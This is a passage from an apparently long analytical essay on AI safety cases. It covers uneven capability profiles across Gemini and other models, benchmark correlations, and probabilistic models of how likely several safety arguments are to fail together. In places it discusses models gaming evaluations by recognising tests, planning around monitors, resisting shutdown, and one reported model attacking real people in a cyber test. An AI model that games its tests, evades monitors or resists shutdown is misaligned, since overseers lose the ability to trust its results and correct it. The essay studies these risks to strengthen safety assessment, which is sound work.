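| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two *z* scores. It is 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model's profile is more even.

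Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and J was almost certain to fall on these two. A perfect AIME score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics, compared with 2.59 on the visual puzzles. A model that answered everything correctly would have a J of 0.47, and almost any model that improves a lot on both tests will move towards that figure.

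The result also depends on the human baseline. The mathematics average comes from students good enough to enter a hard contest, while the visual average comes from a broader group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would make J about 2.0 for the earlier model and 1.3 for the later one.

Clipping is a bigger problem for safety. It stops one extreme score from dominating the index, but it also means that J doesn't change when a model goes from three standard deviations above the human mean to six. Morris and colleagues accept that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the best 1% or 0.1% of people. But a developer worried about superhuman hacking needs to see how far scores go above that limit.

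### Six Gemini models on nine tests

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, tracked more abilities over more models. They first gave six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an adapted version of a standard human intelligence test. All six scored at or above the 98th percentile in working memory, and most did in verbal comprehension. But five scored below the 1st percentile in perceptual reasoning, which covers tasks such as completing visual patterns.

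Many of these scores were at the top or bottom of the human scale, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote nine harder tests with 428 questions in total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of them. The two algebra tests use the same kind of problem about balancing scales, described in words in one test and drawn in the other. In the last test, the model has to identify what is missing from a picture.

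| Model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing patterns | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46 | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62 | 28 | 36 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 69 | 53 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90 | 69 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 95 | 92 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 97 | 80 | 80 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that verbal reasoning matured much faster than visual-perceptual organisation, the ability to make sense of a scene. They call the latter largely stagnant. The error rates support the first claim, that verbal reasoning matured faster. From the first model to the last, errors on algebra word problems fell from 54% to 3%, while errors at finding what is missing from an image fell only from 47% to 20%. OpenAI's models were similarly uneven in visual reasoning.

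The last three models made almost all of the gains at finding what is missing, so "stagnant" fits the first three better. The gap between the two algebra tests also closed completely, so the newest model's trouble isn't with pictures in general. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that current designs lack an internal map of the world, but also suggest that the models may have had too little visual training data. The late gains make the second explanation more plausible, since a basic design limit should have been harder to overcome.

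Gemini's scores became more even overall, but its error rates became less even. The standard deviation of its nine scores fell from 19 percentage points to 8, although Gemini 3.1 Pro got every question right on four tests and at least 97% on three more, which left most of its scores little or no room to rise. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed about as often at algebra in words as at finding what is missing, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about eight times as often at the second. Error rates are probably the better guide for long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the whole attempt.

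These tests are small, and the drop from 84% to 80% in completing patterns amounts to only two questions. The six models also cover only three generations, each with a faster Flash version and a more capable Pro version.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

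The 73% isn't an unbiased estimate of where models are weak. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and the share of visual errors also depends on how many visual questions they included. But other tests from 2026 also point to vision:

- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that include counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three people averaged 96.1%.
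- *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Visual perception caused 53%, failures to infer what a picture implies caused 41%, and abstract reasoning caused only 5%.
- *HumanSightBench* (2026) found unevenness within vision itself. GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but was worse than Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

Models can also be uneven within a single ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar-looking one. Kelly and colleagues measured this by requiring the right answer on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. By that standard, the five best models averaged only 86%.

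This kind of unevenness matters more for a safety case than weak vision does. A model that fails a biology question in testing may answer it when an attacker words it differently, so testers need to try several wordings before relying on a failure as evidence of inability. A model that nearly always follows a restriction may also break it when a request is phrased a certain way. *Humanity's First Exam* includes 52 prompts that test whether models follow strict instructions, such as a ban on something the model would normally write, but like IFEval it involves no attacker.

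### Each model's profile and the differences between models

Jaggedness describes how much one model's abilities differ from each other, whereas the general factor reflects whether the same models are ahead on every test. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in vision. Each model is very uneven, yet the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single principal component would account for all the variation. Each model could therefore become more even while the models differ more from one another, or the reverse.

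Krakauer examined the second question by calculating the first component's share of the variance for each period. The four benchmarks covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. It fell to 64% among four models from after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

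Four models are too few to establish this decline, which Krakauer calls the "fall" of the general factor. If the scores of four models on four tests were random, the first component would account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, so we can't infer from a share of 64% whether a strong general factor remains. The newest models may also have scored too close to the maximum on the older tests for those tests to distinguish between them.

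A steadier comparison adds a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, and has seven models in each of the two middle periods. The general factor's share of the variance fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one, and parallel analysis still found only one component in each. The share is also 77% for all 19 models with complete data, after removing the trend of improvement over time from their scores. The general factor may have weakened as companies began to specialise, but it was still dominant.

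Krakauer also argues that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. That average is not evidence of a trade-off, because the subtraction itself produces a value close to it. When five tests contribute about equally to the component, what remains of each model's scores must add up to nearly zero, which forces the average correlation towards −1/4. Some of the individual correlations are much stronger and may reflect real specialisation.

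Companies seem to change which abilities they favour. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 models. Over four releases, DeepSeek's models went from 11 points above the science score predicted from their coding score to 5 points below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 13 points below its predicted score, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 3 points above. A developer therefore can't assume its next model will have the same strengths and weaknesses as the current one.

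### Would better vision change a safety case?

If a developer gave a current model perfect vision and changed nothing else, most of the arguments in its safety case would fail at about the same level of capability as before. Cyberattacks rely largely on code and text commands. A model can recognise a test from its wording, and can plan around a monitor without seeing anything. A filter on biology questions works the same way however well the model reads pictures. Poor vision therefore makes a model's profile look uneven without separating the capability levels at which these arguments fail.

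Laboratory work is a partial exception, because a novice could photograph a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. But the UK AI Security Institute found that models passed the experts' average at troubleshooting from images in mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also from 2025, identified what was missing from an ordinary picture only 63% of the time. The tests were different, and the models may have been too, but weakness on general visual tests doesn't seem to have done much to stop models from giving novices this kind of help.

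The other exception is operating a computer through its screen. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the tasks that models could complete this way were 40 to 100 times shorter than the ones they could complete in software and reasoning. If the length of the screen-based tasks they could complete doubled about every four months, as it did in software, this gap would amount to a delay of 21 to 27 months.

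METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels. If domains improve at similar rates, a capability profile could stay just as uneven in relative terms, and weak vision would delay an argument's failure by about two years but not prevent it.

Training methods may also make some dangerous abilities rise faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but notes that this may not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt. A program can immediately check whether an exploit worked, but not whether a novice's cells are healthy. This would help explain why models' hacking skills have recently improved more clearly than their practical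 biology skills.

None of these studies measures how evenly the four abilities in a safety case have risen. Of the 39 models in Krakauer's data, only four have a score for instruction-following, and no benchmark tests situational awareness. The human baseline is also a poor fit, since it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to be two standard deviations better than the average adult at refusing harmful requests. It would be more useful to measure how far each ability is from the level at which an argument fails.

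### Floors and spikes

Morris and colleagues give two accounts of how jaggedness affects risk, one about a model's weakest abilities and one about its strongest.

One argument is that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, rarely depend on a single skill. They take reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together, so a model with very uneven, or "jagged", abilities may get stuck and need a person to fill the gap. The danger then depends on the model's floor, the level it reaches across all its abilities, and a rising floor is a warning sign. Morris and colleagues also expect a higher floor to make dangerous spikes more likely, because it gives specialised abilities more to build on. They offer this as a hypothesis and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

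The second account is about spikes, abilities that rise far above the rest. Morris and colleagues give the example of an unexpected jump in finding software vulnerabilities, which could compromise power grids or banks before anyone had improved their defences. Tracking only a model's weakest abilities would miss such a jump. They also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a model is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use the skill safely. Claude Mythos 5's attacks on real people during AISI's cyber test seem close to this problem.

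The two accounts apply to different harms. The table shows three invented models with the same average ability, scored from 0 to 10.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge | Situational awareness | Strategic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Planner | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose a model needs at least 4 in all three abilities to act secretly on its own, and 8 in hazardous knowledge to get a capable attacker past one hard step. The even model can act secretly on its own but can't get the attacker past the hard step. The expert can, because the attacker does the planning, but it can't act secretly on its own. The planner can do neither, although its abilities are exactly as uneven as the expert's.

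If the expert gains one point in each of its two weak abilities, it can cause both harms. The standard deviation of its scores falls from 2.8 to 2.4, so an index of evenness would show the model as only slightly more even. Someone who knew which abilities each harm needs and tracked the lowest-scoring ones would have predicted this.

For scheming, a model's weakest ability is therefore a better guide than its strongest, as long as the developer measures only the abilities that scheming needs. Including vision, which scheming doesn't need, would make the model look safer than it is. For misuse, the model's strongest abilities matter more, especially when the attacker is already skilled. A novice needs help with more of the task, so how much the model helps a novice depends more on its weakest abilities.

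A model's weak capabilities can also stop protecting the developer without any change to the model, because search engines, code tools and other AI models can supply what it lacks. This is one reason Morris and colleagues suggest measuring whole systems as well as models. A developer that counts on weak planning to keep a model from scheming would need to test the model with the tools and partner models it will have after release.

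## If the capabilities are partly separate, how likely is it that all the arguments fail together?

If the capabilities are partly separate, all the arguments can be much less likely to fail together at a given time, but the separation helps less once every capability has risen. Suppose each of three arguments has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.1% if the failures are independent and 10% if a single capability determines all three. It is about 2.8% if the capabilities behind them are as closely correlated as scores on different kinds of benchmark.

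### The threshold model

Let x_j be the level of the ability that would defeat argument *j*, measured in standard deviations from its expected level. The argument fails if x_j is above a threshold *t*. Each x_j combines a part that all the arguments share, *Y*, with a part of its own, Z_j:

x_j = √ρ × *Y* + √(1 − ρ) × Z_j

*Y* and the Z_j are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two of the x_j then have a correlation of ρ, and a threshold of 1.28 gives each argument a 10% chance of failing.

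Bank regulators use the same model for loans. In *Regulatory Capital Modelling for Credit Risk* (Rutkowski and Tarca, 2014), *Y* is the state of the economy, Z_j is one borrower's own luck, and a borrower defaults when its assets fall below some value. In a safety case, the danger comes from high values rather than low ones.

If we knew *Y*, the failures would be independent, because only the separate parts would still be uncertain. The chance that a particular argument fails when *Y* = *y* is

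p(y) = Φ((√ρ × y − t) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With ρ = 0.68, this chance is 1.2% when the shared part is average and 74% when it is two standard deviations above average. All three arguments fail with probability p(y)³, which is about two in a million in the first case and 41% in the second. To get the overall probability, we average over all values of *y*, weighted by the normal density φ(y):

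P(all three fail) = ∫ p(y)³ φ(y) dy

| Relation between the arguments | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.1% | 27% |
| Correlated (ρ = 0.68) | 2.8% | 19% |
| One quantity (ρ = 1) | 10% | 10% |

The 0.68 is Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks from different categories. Nobody has measured the correlation between the arguments in a safety case, so the 2.8% only illustrates how a fairly high correlation would affect the chance that they all fail together.

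The arguments don't all have to be equally correlated, and one fairly separate argument can remove most of the joint risk. In Ai2's comparison, refusal was only weakly related to general reasoning, so the safeguard argument may be more separate than the other two, at least against human attackers. If it fails independently of them, and they have a correlation of 0.68 with each other, the chance that all three fail drops from 2.8% to 0.45%.

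### When every ability rises

Suppose the next generation of models is one standard deviation higher on every ability, while the thresholds and correlations stay the same. The table also shows a rise of two standard deviations.

| Rise in every ability | A given argument fails | All three fail: independent | All three fail: ρ = 0.68 | All three fail: one quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10% |
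| One standard deviation | 39% | 6% | 21% | 39% |
| Two standard deviations | 76% | 45% | 60% | 76% |

Before the rise, the arguments are 100 times less likely to all fail together if they are independent than if they all depend on a single quantity. That factor falls to about seven after a rise of one standard deviation, and to less than two after a rise of two. Separate capabilities make joint failure less likely at any given time, but it still becomes more likely as the capabilities rise together.

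Abilities could be uncorrelated among models released in the same month and still all rise from year to year, because developers train for all of them. A low correlation among current models would therefore support a developer's current safety case, but not necessarily its next one.

The developer can also strengthen an argument as capability rises. Suppose it improves its safeguards quickly enough to keep that argument's chance of failure at 10%, while the chance for each of the other two rises to 39%. With a correlation of 0.68, the chance that all three fail is then 8%, compared with 21% if the first had also risen to 39%. If one quantity drives everything, the chance is 10% instead of 39%. Strengthening one argument is therefore worthwhile even if the common-cause claim is right.

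### How far apart the failures would be

If abilities keep rising and nobody strengthens the arguments, all of them eventually fail. Separateness can still put time between the failures, so that the first serves as a warning. An argument fails once the trend has risen by *t* − x_j. With equal thresholds, the gap between the first and last failures is the difference between the largest and smallest x_j. The shared part cancels out, and the average gap is

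√(1 − ρ) × 1.69 standard deviations

where 1.69 is the average distance between the highest and lowest of three independent standard normal values. The gap averages 1.69 standard deviations if the arguments are independent, 0.96 if their correlation is 0.68, and zero if one quantity drives them all.

If every ability rose by one standard deviation a year, the average gap would be about 20 months for independent arguments and 11 months with a correlation of 0.68. But the gap would vary a lot, and with the same correlation it would be shorter than six months about one time in five.

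A single capability can also produce gaps between failures if the arguments have different thresholds. For example, a threshold that gives a 1% chance of failure is about one standard deviation higher than one that gives 10%. A developer that knew both thresholds could predict which argument would fail first. With separate abilities, the order is harder to predict, so the developer has to keep watching all of them.

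Noticing the first failure can take months. METR reported on November 5, 2026 that Anthropic's models of July 15 had plausibly passed an early warning threshold, a delay of almost four months. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but a similar delay would use up about a third of an 11-month gap. Warnings can also come from accidents instead of planned tests. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

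A developer also needs a way to use the time a warning gives. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve. For example, if models started to resist being shut down, a developer could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. But the method would have to be ready when the warning came, and developing one could easily take longer than a year.

### A fault that affects all the evidence

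Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the model's ability to recognise tests makes all the evidence unreliable at once, and we cautiously count all three arguments as failed when it does. The chance of joint failure becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × P(all three fail for other reasons)

With the shared fault included, the chance that all the arguments fail together is 5.1% if they are independent, 7.7% if their correlation is 0.68, and 14.5% if they all depend on one quantity. Independent arguments are now only about a third less likely to fail together than correlated ones, whereas they were 28 times less likely without the shared fault.

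Counting every argument as failed when a model games its tests is pessimistic, since the model may still be safe. If all three arguments are actually false in only one fifth of these cases, the chance that otherwise independent arguments all fail is still 1.1%, which is 11 times the chance without the fault.

The 5% is invented, but a much smaller figure would still matter. For independent arguments, the shared fault is the larger risk unless its probability is below about 0.1%. It is hard to be that sure of any complicated argument, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable*. They write the probability of a catastrophe *X* as

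P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where *A* means that the argument for the estimate is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Safety cases differ from biomedical papers, but they are long, new and hard to check, so an ordinary mistake that affects the whole case could be more likely than three independent arguments all failing by chance.

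A second argument reduces the risk of joint failure most when its evidence could not be wrong for the same reason as the first argument's. For example, tests of an external filter don't depend on the model behaving naturally.

The shared fault matters less after a large rise in capability. With a correlation of 0.68 and a rise of one standard deviation, it increases the chance that all the arguments fail together only from 21% to 25%, so better protection against test recognition would leave most of that risk.

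### When a second argument adds confidence

Engineers had studied this problem before anyone wrote safety cases for AI. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, a second argument raises confidence from 81% to 89.1% if the two arguments' assumptions fail independently. If both assumptions are false 5% of the time, which they consider a plausible degree of dependence, confidence rises only to 85.5%. In the threshold model, two arguments with a correlation of 0.68 fail together 4.5% of the time, which would give a similar confidence of 85.9% by Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula.

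They also considered choosing assumptions that are unlikely to be false together, which they call "forced diversity". If the chance that both are false is half what it would be under independence, confidence rises only from 89.1% to 89.55%. Even if the assumptions could never both be false, confidence would be 90%, because the evidence leaves a 10% doubt. Once they are nearly independent, better evidence raises confidence more than separating the arguments further.

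Even if separate teams make the arguments, their errors may not be independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists who measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, these physicists overestimated the accuracy of their results, even though they worked in different parts of the world and checked one another's work.

Difficult cases can also make independently built safeguards fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that differences in difficulty are enough to cause this. Suppose half of harmful requests are easy to catch and half are hard. Each of two filters misses 1% of the easy requests and 19% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if the filters fail independently on any given request, together they miss 1.8% of all requests, not the 1% we would get by multiplying 10% by 10%.

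Littlewood and Wright worked out a fuller example for the claim that a system fails less than once per thousand demands. One argument relies on thousands of test runs without a failure. It depends on a correct oracle, the standard that decides whether each run passed. The other relies on a proof that the software meets its specification, so it depends on the specification being correct. In the favourable case, each argument alone left 12% doubt, and the two together left 4.5%.

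The result depended heavily on whether the oracle and the specification were wrong at the same time. In one example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8%, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle was always wrong too.

In one of the odd cases where a second argument reduces confidence, testing alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, and the proof alone raised it to 96.6%. Together they raised it to only 96.7%, because Littlewood and Wright cautiously assumed that every system would pass a proof against a wrong specification. A successful proof was therefore evidence that the specification might be wrong, and it raised the chance of this from about 0.04% to 3.7%. A system built to a wrong specification was also more likely to be unsafe.

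Something similar could happen with an AI model's behaviour in tests. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is gaming its tests. A model that games them has a perfect record 90% of the time, but an honest one does only 20% of the time because it makes occasional mistakes. A perfect record then raises the chance of gaming from 5% to 19%. If gaming would also undermine the other evidence, the developer could end up less confident than before the test.

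This can happen, but it isn't a general rule. Some of the beliefs in the example look unrealistic, and Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts would hold them. In many of their other cases the second argument helped, usually most when doubts about the two assumptions were only weakly related.

### How much the assumptions matter

The capability levels at which the arguments fail can change even if the AI model doesn't. Attackers may get better tools and so need less capability from the model, while better filters would mean they need more. Developers are also unsure where these thresholds are. If the same experts estimated several of them and underestimated what attackers can do, several arguments may be weaker than they seem. Joint failure would then be more likely than the correlation between abilities suggests.

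Rutkowski and Tarca note that normal distributions tend to underestimate extreme risks in finance. They also consider Student's t distribution, under which even uncorrelated quantities are not independent, because their extreme values tend to occur together.

Replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has fairly heavy tails, raises the chance of joint failure at a correlation of 0.68 only from 2.8% to 3.4%. The difference is proportionally much larger when each argument looks safer. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the correlations are zero, all three fail one time in a million under the normal distribution and about 160 times in a million under the t distribution. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when a developer claims that the risk is tiny.

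The 0.68 correlation comes partly from comparing models released years apart, so it already includes some of the shared trend, and adding a further rise partly counts that trend twice. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.48 between groups of tasks after adjusting for model size. That would make the chance of joint failure about 1.5% before any rise, which is still 15 times the chance if the arguments were independent.

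The weakest assumption is probably that differences between models can stand in for uncertainty about one model. Benchmark correlations show whether models that are good at biology also tend to be good at planning. But a developer writing a safety case has already tested its own model and knows roughly how capable it is. The developer needs to know whether, if it has underestimated the model's ability in biology, it is likely to have underestimated the model's ability to plan too.

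The correlation between these errors could be higher or lower than the correlation between abilities. If the testers gave the model poor tools, it would look too weak on both tests even if its abilities in biology and planning were unrelated. Badly written questions in one exam, however, would probably not affect the results of the other.

The 10% for each argument is also invented. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a way to calculate confidence based on how a safety case breaks its claims into smaller ones. A developer could use a method like this to get a separate figure for each argument. To estimate the correlation, the developer could record its predictions about each ability before every release, compare them with what people later find the model can do, and check whether the errors tend to occur together. A precise estimate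 would require many releases, but even a few large errors in the same direction would be a reason not to treat the arguments as independent.
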